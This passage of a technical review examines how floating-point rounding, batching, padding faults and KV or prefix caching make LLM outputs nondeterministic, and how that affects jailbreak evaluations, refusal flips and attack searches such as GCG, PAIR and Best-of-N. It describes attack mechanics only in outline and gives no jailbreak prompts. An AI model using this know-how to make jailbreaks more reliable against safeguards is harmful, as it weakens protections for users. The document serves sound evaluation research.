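Text length can also matter. In one BF16 test with texts of 384 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the logit gaps, while a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes had any effect. A team that tested only at 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that its results were fully repeatable.

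The same misunderstanding can arise when a team reruns a jailbreak test on its own computer. If the software forms the same batches in the same order, the second run may match the first exactly, and the team may conclude that there is no noise. Rounding could still change some of the responses if the team used a different batch size or sent the same requests to a busy commercial server. In the terms used earlier, rounding is a fixed difference of setup when the batch size changes and a source of noise on the busy server.

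A change of number format is also a fixed difference. When Du and colleagues switched only the format, between BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware, 49% to 100% of responses changed, depending on the model and the task. Repeated runs within either format were identical. For one small model on mathematics problems, 59 of 100 responses changed. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16, which is so coarse that two slightly different scores can round to the same number.

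### How far can rounding move a test score?

Yuan and colleagues gave mathematics and programming problems to four models under greedy decoding. They ran each test in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24 (30 problems), BF16 | MATH500 (500 problems), BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
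|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The abstract's claim of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" comes from the first number, which is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. But the test had only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about five problems out of 500.

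If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, and each configuration were an independent attempt, the standard deviation of its score would be 9.1 points. Changing the hardware or batch size therefore moved this model's AIME'24 score about as much as a new seed could be expected to. The measured 9.15 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 configurations.

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two, so near-ties had many more chances to occur. The two most likely next tokens were also often very close in probability. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's responses diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy changed by only about a point, so most of these differences must have left the answer's correctness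 unchanged or cancelled out in the total.

Averaging several sampled answers reduces the variation. With 16 sampled answers per problem, the first model's average accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six BF16 configurations. With 64 answers, it was 0.4 points. The FP32 figure for 64 answers was higher, at 0.7 points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems. When the variation is this small, it is hard to distinguish the effect of the number format from chance.

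These scores all measure correct answers, and one wrong step in a long derivation can make the final answer wrong. The first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal, so the size of the effect on jailbreak tests has to be measured separately.

### When the cause is a software fault

Besides rounding, mistakes in handling padding can change a response when the prompt is part of a batch. The software usually handles a batch as a table with one row per prompt, and fills the shorter rows with meaningless padding tokens so that all rows are the same length. It must make the model ignore these tokens and count positions from the real start of the prompt. If the software gets either wrong, the model effectively receives a different prompt, and more precise arithmetic won't help.

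*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for jailbreak research, reports that greedy responses often changed when prompts of different lengths were run in a batch instead of one at a time. This happened with a standard text-generation routine from Hugging Face, a popular software library. For Llama 3.1 8B, with responses limited to 256 tokens, batched and single-prompt responses matched only 19% of the time. With a corrected routine, they matched 71% of the time. The paper attributes the problem to the unequal prompt lengths and considers the differences too large to be explained by rounding. It doesn't explicitly identify padding as the cause, but elsewhere it lists incorrect padding among the common faults in the library's models.

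The paper also compares how many tokens matched, on average, before the batched response diverged from the single one:

| Model | Standard routine | Corrected routine |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |

The result for Zephyr-7B-R2D2 is the clearest sign of a fault. Its batched responses usually differed starting at the first token, and near-ties are not common enough to explain that. HarmBench trained this model to resist jailbreaks, so the error could easily affect a published comparison of defences.

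For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 7.5 matching tokens is also suspiciously low. At the rates Chu and colleagues measured for this model, the first change caused by rounding would typically come after 200 tokens or more. Even the corrected average of about 53 is below that, though short responses could explain some of the shortfall. They would also help explain how the average could be so low when 71% of responses matched completely. If every response ran to 256 tokens, those complete matches would make the average much higher.

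The correction did not help every model. Phi-3-mini's outputs matched for fewer tokens than before, and the paper does not explain why. A team can look for this kind of fault by running a sample of prompts singly and in batches, and checking where the responses first differ. If many responses differ within the first few tokens, that suggests a software fault, especially if one token was clearly the most probable at that point when the prompt ran alone.

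## How does cached computation change the output?

A response can also change because the server reuses calculations it saved earlier. Language models store intermediate results for text they have already processed to avoid recalculating them. Reusing these results would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it can, because saved and recalculated numbers often come from sums done in a different order. This can happen even when a server handles one request at a time, so fixing the batch size does not prevent it.

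### What a KV cache stores

Nearly all large language models use attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In every layer, the model calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process token $t$, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to $t$ and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

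where $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model can therefore calculate them once and keep them in a KV cache.

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the model has written 200 more. To write the next token, a model with a cache processes only the latest token instead of all 300. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes this kind of cache as the default for every model in the library, with a setting to turn it off.

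*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cache holds no information that the model couldn't recalculate. Six small models each generated 30 tokens with greedy decoding, with and without a cache, and all the tokens matched. But the proof that cached and uncached calculations agree exactly assumes that the operations happen in the same order. The test was also short. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, all 180 tokens would still match 41% of the time.

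### Whole prompts and single tokens

A model normally processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes the response one token at a time, which is called decoding. For a 300-token prompt, the software multiplies a table of 300 rows by the model's weights during prefill, but only one row at each decoding step. It often divides up the work differently for each stage, just as it does for large and small batches of requests.

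Servers may also process a long prompt in chunks so that it doesn't hold up other users. They may keep a prefix cache, which is a KV cache for opening text that several requests share, such as a long set of instructions or the conversation so far. A new request with the same opening then needs prefill only for the part that follows.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often these choices leave the logits exactly the same. They ran two models in BF16 using the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models. Each cell gives the number of comparisons in which every bit of every logit matched.

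| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM | Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang | Gemma-3-4B, vLLM | Gemma-3-4B, SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different chunk sizes | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Prefill and decoding | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| New and reused prefix | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

This test is very strict, because one different bit among more than 100,000 logits counts as a mismatch. Most of these differences would not change the chosen token, but the table shows that the logits usually don't match exactly when a server reuses a prefix.

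### When the result depends on earlier requests

A prefix cache makes the calculation for one request depend on what the server handled before it. If the prompt's opening text is still in the cache, the server processes only the tokens after it. Otherwise, it processes the whole prompt. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), written by SGLang's developers, lists the prefix cache and changing batches as reasons why SGLang's output varies even at temperature 0.

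*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) provides the most careful measurement of how caching affects text. It used greedy decoding and sent requests one at a time, which rules out sampling and batching as causes. The main workload was 80 episodes of about ten requests each, in which a model completes a task by calling software tools. Each request repeats the whole transcript so far, so nearly all of the prompt can come from the cache.

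With prefix reuse off, two runs of the same workload were identical in all ten configurations tested, across 277,280 tokens. Turning prefix reuse on changed between 36% and 91% of the episodes, depending on the configuration. An episode counts as changed if even one token differs, and a changed tool call can alter everything that follows.

Responses to single questions were much more stable, at least in 16-bit precision. On 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard test set, reusing the prefix changed 3.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses. When the model's weights were quantized to 8, 4 or 3 bits, it changed 41.5% to 48%. Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory, and is common when people run models on their own computers.

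In an experiment with llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, quantization increased the cache's effect on the logits but didn't make near-ties much more common. In the tool-use episodes, caching typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.028 in 16-bit precision and by 0.16 with 4-bit weights. Converting the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file and running them with the ordinary 16-bit routines reduced the change to 0.027. Most of the increase must therefore come from the special arithmetic for quantized weights, and other software may not behave the same way.

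The 4-bit model also shows how much protection a larger gap gives. This table covers the tokens up to the first difference in each episode:

| Gap between the top two logits | Tokens | Changed by prefix reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 (42%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 (24%) |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 (8%) |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Earlier requests can also change the output of later ones. Since October 2025, llama.cpp has had a second cache that stores whole conversations and looks for the one most similar to a new request. With this cache at its default setting, running the same workload twice on one server changed 31 of 80 episodes between the runs. With it off, only the first episode changed, and the first run had started that episode with an empty cache. On vLLM, two runs on freshly started servers were identical, but repeating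 the workload without a restart changed seven episodes in one session and 22 in another.

According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, llama.cpp's documentation warns that reusing a prefix can make results nondeterministic, but neither the documentation nor the issue tracker mentions the second cache as a separate cause.

### Does the cache change every response?

In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) make the much stronger claim that responses generated with and without the KV cache differed in all 31,500 pairs they compared. They gave 700 GSM8K problems to LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B in FP16. Each model wrote up to 128 tokens with the cache on, and again with it off, recalculating the whole text for every new token. They repeated this with greedy decoding and two kinds of sampling, using five seeds for each.

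They also measured the KL divergence between the token probabilities with and without the cache, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. As a control, they ran 600 problems per model in both FP16 and FP32, for only 32 tokens. The main results below are for greedy decoding.

| Model | Average KL, main test (FP16) | Average KL, control (FP16) | Changed tokens, control (FP16) | Average KL, control (FP32) |
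|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.68 | 0.113 | 1.15% | 0.000000028 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.46 | 0.122 | 1.14% | 0.000000025 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.66 | 0.112 | 1.03% | 0.000000028 |

No tokens changed in FP32. Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that FP16 rounding is the only cause of the differences, and that FP32 reduces them by more than eight orders of magnitude. That figure comes from comparing the FP32 control with the main test. Comparing it with the FP16 control is fairer, and gives a reduction by a factor of about four to five million, or between six and seven orders of magnitude.

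The bigger problem is that the two sets of FP16 results are hard to reconcile. If each token had an independent 1.15% chance of changing, 77% of 128-token responses would contain at least one change, which is well short of 31,500 out of 31,500.

A KL divergence above 10 is also far too large to come from rounding. At 10, a typical token that the model would write with the cache is about 22,000 times less likely without it. If two tokens are tied and rounding shifts the gap between their logits by 0.0625, the KL divergence is only about 0.0005. Qasim and colleagues found values of 7 to 14 when they deleted part of the text from the cache, which effectively made the model continue a different text.

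The control results fit this explanation. Dividing the average KL by the share of changed tokens gives about 10 for all three models. Perhaps the two calculations agreed almost perfectly at 99% of the tokens, and the remaining 1% had a KL of around 10 because the texts already differed by that point. If so, the two versions in the main test must have been working from different text almost from the start.

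Chodavarapu and Xu report that when they compare outputs with the cache on and off, at least half of the first differences occur at what they call the first generated token. But they also found that prefill gives identical results in both cases. The first token comes directly from prefill, so it should be the same.

They may have started counting one token later. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user found that the scores differed from the second generated token onwards, which is where one would expect a difference to begin. Someone later in the thread identified BF16 as the cause and switched to FP32. But a different way of counting would not explain why at least half of the responses changed at a single step, when the expected rate, based on the control, is about 1%.

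A mistake in the code seems more likely. Chodavarapu and Xu wrote their own generation loop to record all the logits. If such a loop gives a token the wrong position or feeds it in twice, the model receives different input. Errors like this are easy to make. Qasim and colleagues' cache-free calculation mishandled Gemma-3-4B's sliding windows, which limit how many earlier tokens some layers can use, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25%, the level of guessing. In another forum thread, *Significant generation degradation and repetition loops when enabling KV-cache for Qwen3-VL*, a user saw much worse text with the cache on, and a reply attributed the problem to the user's own loop. None of this proves the main test was faulty, but the code is worth checking before anyone relies on the 100% figure.

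If there was a fault, the FP32 control probably didn't have it, because a misplaced token would change the output at any precision. The control is good evidence that 16-bit rounding caused the roughly 1% of changed tokens in its own FP16 runs. It doesn't show that rounding caused the differences in the main test, or that FP32 removes every change, since 32 tokens is short and Yuan and colleagues still saw 2.2% of one model's longer responses diverge in FP32.

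The reported effect on accuracy also needs replication. The models solved more problems with the cache on in eight of nine conditions. Mistral with greedy decoding, for example, solved 6.6% with the cache on and 2.0% with it off. These scores are very low, partly because many responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The significance tests use 3,500 pairs per condition, but with greedy decoding the five seeds should give five identical copies of the same 700 pairs, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

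*Same Request, Different Answer* found no such advantage. Reusing a prefix changed whether the answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 comparisons, 13 times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. The average effect on accuracy was +0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.15. The paper also describes a separate study by Lorup that found changes in both directions and no clear effect on the average. Neither study repeats Chodavarapu and Xu's experiment exactly, because both compare a reused cache with a recalculated one rather than turning caching off for every token.

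### When the search and the final test disagree

A prefix cache suits attack searches such as GCG, which tests many strings of tokens after the same harmful request. The software can process the request once, save its keys and values, and compute only the part that changes. The team might then run the final test with a different program that processes each full prompt from the beginning.

The search and the final test can give different results for the same prompt. Suppose the search finds a string that makes the logit for "Sure" 0.02 higher than the logit for "I", and counts this as a success. In the final test, rounding moves the gap by 0.03 in the other direction, so "I" has the higher logit and the model refuses.

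These errors may not cancel out. An attack that stops at its first success is likely to stop soon after "Sure" becomes the most likely token, when its lead may still be small. Some of these successes then become refusals in the final test. The opposite error is rarer because when the search scores a string as a failure, the attack keeps searching instead of submitting it, at least until it runs out of attempts. An attack that continues to improve its string after the first success would lose fewer successes in the final test, so the mismatch could favour it over an equally strong attack that stops early.

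This argument is based on how the searches work. Neither Chodavarapu and Xu nor *Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect on jailbreaks. A team can measure it by scoring a sample of its final prompts twice, once with the cached prefix and once from the beginning. It also needs to make sure that both stages use exactly the same tokens. The toolkit in *AdversariaLLM* helps because it saves the tokens sent to the model at every step of an attack. The paper warns that results can vary with hardware and batch size but doesn't discuss prefix caches.

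### Why rerunning the test does not reveal it

Reusing a cached prefix can change a model's output in a way that repeats exactly. *Same Request, Different Answer* ran 100 GSM8K problems four times each, twice with a reused prefix and twice with the prefix recalculated, with the cache in a known state each time. For each problem, the two responses from the same method were always identical. But with 4-bit weights, the cached response differed from the recalculated one on 43 of the 100 problems. Two more sessions, with the problems in a different order, gave the same responses.

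If a team tests an attack on a 4-bit model with prefix reuse on and restarts the server before each run, identical results don't rule out a numerical effect from the cache, just as they don't with a fixed batch size. Many responses could still be different without the cache, and the judge might label a few of them differently.

This bias doesn't have to favour success or failure. About 1.5% of outcomes changed in the mathematics results, so it might move a test of 100 requests by a point or two. Jailbreak tests could be more or less sensitive.

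If the team doesn't restart the server between runs, the cache can contain different text each time, and its effect on the output looks like noise. The cache can also distort a comparison if the team always runs attack A before attack B, because B then always starts with whatever A left in the cache.

The simplest check is to repeat part of the test with prefix reuse off. Each request in the tool-use episodes took about three times as long this way, so a team may not want to repeat the whole test. The team should also confirm that the cache is off or empty. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache intact. The version of vLLM tested there did not report how many tokens came from the cache, so the only way to find out was to read the server's log.

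## Do rounding differences change refusals and attack success?

Rounding differences can turn a refusal into compliance, but this is rare when the prompt stays the same. A different batch size typically changes the label for fewer than 3 requests in 100, and many of those changes cancel out in the total. An automated attack could be more sensitive because it compares thousands of candidate prompts before choosing one, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

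### Refusals at different batch sizes

The most direct evidence comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper that combines four studies, A to D. All four use greedy decoding and small models, mostly with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The basic method is to run the same prompt under two serving conditions, such as alone and in a batch of eight, and check whether the response's label changes.

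Study A covered three models and 31,410 scored responses. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak-style prompts and questions that probe for social bias. Capability questions, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, served as a control, since random changes in the text should affect both groups about equally. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. In a smaller replication on prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

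Refusals are less fragile than this suggests. When Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, for instance where the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or one case in 600.

The correction also removes most of the contrast with the control, because the corrected 0.16% is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability labels. A similar review would probably have removed fewer of the capability flips, since many of those questions are multiple choice and easier to score. Study A therefore gives little reason to think that rounding affects refusals more than other answers. The 0.16% is rough, because one person did the whole review and nobody checked the labels.

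Sending requests at the same moment doesn't guarantee that the server processes them together, so Kadadekar also ran a version with explicit batches. Safety labels changed in 0.80% of cases in that version, and the results agreed with the first method 99.4% of the time.

### Other models and other people's requests

Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models. Overall, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the contrast found in Study A did not appear in Study B. The type of safety training had no detectable relationship with how often labels changed, although 15 models are too few to rule one out.

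The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.909. Kadadekar suggests using this to screen models, which seems sensible, but some correlation is expected because a label can't change unless the text does (if the scorer is consistent), and every rewording gives an automated scorer another chance to make a mistake. The manual review covered only Study A. If the same share of Study B's flips were real, the highest rate would be about 0.6% instead of 2.39%.

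The direction of the flips matters more for an attack success rate than their number. In Study B, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way, a net change of 78 out of 240. For a model with a 2.39% flip rate and the same mix of directions, the rate of compliance would move by only

$$2.39 \times \frac{159-81}{240} \approx 0.8$$

percentage points.

Study C tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. It used 14,250 records and five kinds of batch, on a server that adds and removes requests while the batch is running. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more, which is far larger than the effects in Study A. The server's records confirmed for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. The result is evidence against a large effect, but the study could easily have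 missed an effect as small as rounding would probably cause.

Of the 31 flips with a clear direction in Study C, 28 were towards the unsafe answer. Such a lopsided split would be unlikely to arise by chance if the flips were independent. However, they came from three conditions, and the same few prompts may have flipped in each, which would leave far fewer than 31 independent observations. In Study B, more of the flips were towards the safe answer. Kadadekar treats the pattern as something to monitor and doesn't recommend keeping certain requests apart.

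### Are the flips really due to rounding?

In Study D, Kadadekar reran 55 candidate flips from Study A on one type of GPU, the H100. With the standard version of vLLM, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. After Kadadekar switched on vLLM's batch-invariant GPU routines, known as kernels, no labels flipped and no texts changed.

This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes, at least on this hardware and software. Kadadekar chose these 55 cases because they had flipped before, so they don't show how common such changes are. Even among these cases, only 22 flipped again with the standard software, and only 15 of those flipped in the same direction as the first time. Some of the 22 may also be scoring errors like those the manual review found in Study A. The test used the same three small models, so larger models that run across several GPUs still need to be tested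 separately.

### Why did Larsen find so many more flips?

At temperature 0, Larsen found flips on 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, which is 30 to 75 times Kadadekar's corrected rate. Much of this gap comes from how the two studies count flips.

Larsen counted a flip if any of five runs had a different label, whereas Kadadekar compared two conditions. Five runs make ten possible pairs. If one label out of five is unusual, four of the ten pairs disagree, and if the labels split three to two, six pairs disagree. Let $F$ be the share of requests with a flip, and $S$ the average share of labels that match the majority for their request. If no request receives all three labels, two randomly chosen runs disagree on a share of requests equal to

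$$0.2F + (1-S)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $F$ is 5.1% and $S$ is 98.5%, which gives 2.5%.

Larsen also used three labels. Across all temperatures, treating partial answers as refusals removed 54% of the flips. The last column below is based on the assumption that the reduction is the same at temperature 0.

| Model | Flips over five runs | Estimate for two runs, three labels | Estimate for two runs, two labels |
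|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% |

The last column mostly falls within the range of Kadadekar's Study B, 0.00% to 2.39%. Neither set of figures has had a manual review.

Some of Larsen's flips come from the judge. The main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, and only the second judge ran at 0. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the main judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. So the judge, not rounding, caused at least nine of this model's 81 flips at that temperature. The true number is probably higher, because the check only works when all five responses match exactly. Across all temperatures, the judge gave the two responses different labels in 3.61% of pairs of identical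 Qwen2.5 responses, not far below the 4.6% in the table. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was only 0.44%, so most of that model's flips probably come from changes in the text.

The requests also differed. Larsen's set included 112 requests related to copyright, a category that Kadadekar's safety prompts did not have. For 89.3% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with 22% for hacking and zero for self-harm. Near-ties between refusing and complying are more common when a model does not clearly classify a request as harmful or harmless, so a few dozen such requests can raise the average considerably.

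Number formats may explain some of the remaining gap. In the test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed about seven times as many tokens in BF16 as in FP16. Kadadekar's models ran in FP16. Larsen doesn't list a format, but if it was BF16, a common default, more tokens would change.

Results in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that totals are fairly stable. The paper reports two sets of refusal rates for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measured on 100 harmful requests written in look-alike characters. The two sets differed by at most one percentage point for any model. On 100 harmless requests in the same characters, refusal rates for three of the four models were 3 points higher in the second set. Three identical shifts look more like a small change in the setup than random noise.

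### Sending the same attack prompt again

Most of these requests were plain. Attack prompts could behave differently because the attack has deliberately moved the model away from its usual refusal.

Alotaibi and Ahmed replayed 700 prompts from their genetic search under greedy decoding, and 6.3% of the responses changed. They attribute this to differences in how the software assembled the batches. Half of the changed responses matched the original for at least 448 characters, and by then the model has usually refused or started to comply. They don't report how many labels changed, but rounding in the final response can have changed at most 6.3% of the labels. Two searches with different seeds disagreed on about 15% of requests, so rounding in the final response probably explains only a small part of that disagreement.

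Their attack may also have produced unusually stable prompts. Without a safeguard, the search continued until Vicuna-7B was almost certain to begin with the attack's target words, so a near-tie between possible opening words was unlikely. An attack that stops at its first success could leave the model much closer to refusing.

Chouldechova and colleagues came across the same problem while studying how sampling settings affect success rates. One setting let the model pick only the most likely token, which should be equivalent to greedy decoding. They collected 49 responses to each prompt and labeled them with a deterministic classifier. Every prompt should have succeeded either 49 times or never, but some succeeded only part of the time.

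They checked for a bug by calling the Hugging Face library directly, without the rest of their code, and the responses still varied occasionally. In one pair of nearly identical responses, the first had "people's behavior" where the second had "people's thoughts and behaviors". They suspect BF16 and the way the library had split the model across four GPUs, but did not test the two separately.

Exact ties are another possible explanation. If two tokens share the highest score, a rule that keeps "the top token" may keep both, and sampling then picks one at random. According to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a comparison of programs for running language models, PyTorch always picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which parallel calculation finishes first. Greedy decoding in LMDeploy can therefore pick different tokens from one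 run to the next.

Tests on commercial models suggest that most attack prompts are not this close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each of them 100 more times. At temperature 0, most either kept succeeding or kept failing, even though the wording of the responses still varied. When a prompt's success probability is near 0 or 1, rounding differences can rarely change whether it succeeds.

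JailbreakBench comes closest to measuring the effect on ASR directly. In a brief note, Chao and colleagues report that success rates differed by at most 1% to 3% between models run on their own computers and the same models on a commercial hosting service. They consider GPU randomness on local machines usually negligible. The hosting service may have differed in other ways, such as its number format or prompt template, so rounding may account for only part of the difference.

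Small effects can become large if the tester counts a request as a success when any one of many attempts works. One attack in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) was supposed to produce 100 varied prompts per request but repeated a single prompt for each. The target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 attempts differed only through batching. If the model complied even once, the request would count as a success, and server noise would be counted as attack strength. The researchers found the fault by counting distinct prompts per request, and they now treat the affected results as single attempts.

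### How an attack's search can amplify rounding

So far the prompt has been fixed, so rounding could only change the response. During an attack's search, it can also change the prompt.

By default, GCG runs for 500 steps. At each step, it tests 512 strings and keeps the one with the lowest loss, a score that falls as the wanted opening becomes more likely. Suppose the two best strings have losses of 1.497 and 1.503. BF16 values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so if the software stores losses in BF16, both round to 1.5. The strings are then tied, and the search may keep whichever comes first in the list.

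Storing the losses in FP32 prevents most exact ties. But the losses depend on logits that may already contain 16-bit rounding errors, and a different batch size can change those errors enough to reverse the order of two candidates with nearly equal losses.

The choice barely matters at that step, because the two strings are almost equally good. It matters afterwards, because GCG uses the winning string to decide which changes to try next. With a different winner, the same seed leads to different candidates, and the two searches move further apart. Suppose rounding changes the winner at only 1% of steps. The chance that it happens at least once in 500 steps is

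$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

PAIR has a similar weak point, because each new prompt builds on the previous exchange. An attack with a fixed list of prompts doesn't have this feedback, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's fixed-prompt attacks gave exactly the same responses in every repetition.

Candidates are probably this close more often when the search is making little progress. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) found that scores from a commercial model varied during its search. The gap between the best and worst prompts it had kept was usually much larger than this variation, but could narrow when the attack made little progress. What a search like GCG keeps depends on the gap between the best two prompts, which is even smaller.

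Repeated steps can add a lot of variation, as they did in the tool-use episodes in *Same Request, Different Answer*, which had only about ten linked requests each. An attack's search can have hundreds of steps, but a different path doesn't necessarily lead to a different outcome.

Once rounding has made two searches with the same seed separate, they behave much like searches with different seeds, so the variation between seeds gives a rough idea of how much rounding could change ASR. For Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search on Vicuna-7B, the difference between two runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of just under 4 points on 100 requests. Rounding would probably add no more than this, and less if the searches separate late. Averaging over several seeds therefore covers most of this variation. A team that reports only one seed can't assume that others will get the same result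 with that seed on another GPU.

*AdversariaLLM* warns about hardware but doesn't report how much it changes the ASR. (The paper also notes that results can vary because some prompt templates automatically insert the current date.) No published study seems to have repeated whole attack runs with the same seeds while varying the hardware, batch size or cache setting, as Yuan and colleagues did for mathematics problems. It is therefore plausible that rounding affects the ASR through the search, but the effect has not been measured.

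A team could measure the effect of rounding differences by running an attack with one seed at several batch sizes, and then with several seeds at one batch size. If the results vary as much in the first test as in the second, fixing the seed does little to make the attack reproducible on other systems.

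## Does deterministic inference solve the problem?

People who run models on their own hardware can already use software that returns the same response to the same request every time. This software removes the variation caused by rounding but makes the model slower. It does not reduce the variation between seeds, which is probably larger in most jailbreak tests.

### Fixing the order of addition

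Batch-invariant software adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, however busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that involve long sums, to work this way. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to divide up the work the same way for every batch size. This is inefficient for some sizes, and it ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

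Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums get longer as the text grows. Suppose the model combines the values of 1,000 earlier tokens. Ordinary software divides them evenly among the available cores, for example into four groups of 250. With a different load it might make two groups of 500, which would change the rounding. The batch-invariant version fixes the group size. If the size is 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232.

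The KV cache needs similar care. Suppose the software processes tokens in blocks of 32, and there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens would fill exactly four blocks. The batch-invariant version adds the new keys and values to the cache first, so it uses the same four blocks with or without cached tokens.

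To measure the slowdown, the company generated 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improvement to the attention routine reduced the time to 42 seconds, which is 61.5% longer than the default. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, which uses some of the same kernels. The two programs have different default speeds, so these percentages don't show which one is faster.

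vLLM and SGLang now both have a built-in deterministic mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta version and lists several dozen tested models. It says the mode may reduce speed but gives no figures. The mode runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H and B series. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the prefix cache works in SGLang's mode with some attention routines, including FlashAttention 3 and Triton, but not with FlashInfer.

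### How complete are the deterministic modes?

Qin and colleagues repeated their bit-by-bit comparison of logits on Llama-3.1-8B with the deterministic modes switched on. vLLM's logits matched in all 784 comparisons with either of two attention routines. SGLang, whose documentation claims "fully deterministic inference", also matched in all of them with FlashAttention 3, but with Triton it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decoding.

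The results for Gemma-3-4B were much worse. Each cell shows how many comparisons matched exactly:

| Comparison | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different batches | 193 of 296 | 242 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| Different chunk sizes | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Prefill and decoding | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
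| New and reused prefix | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

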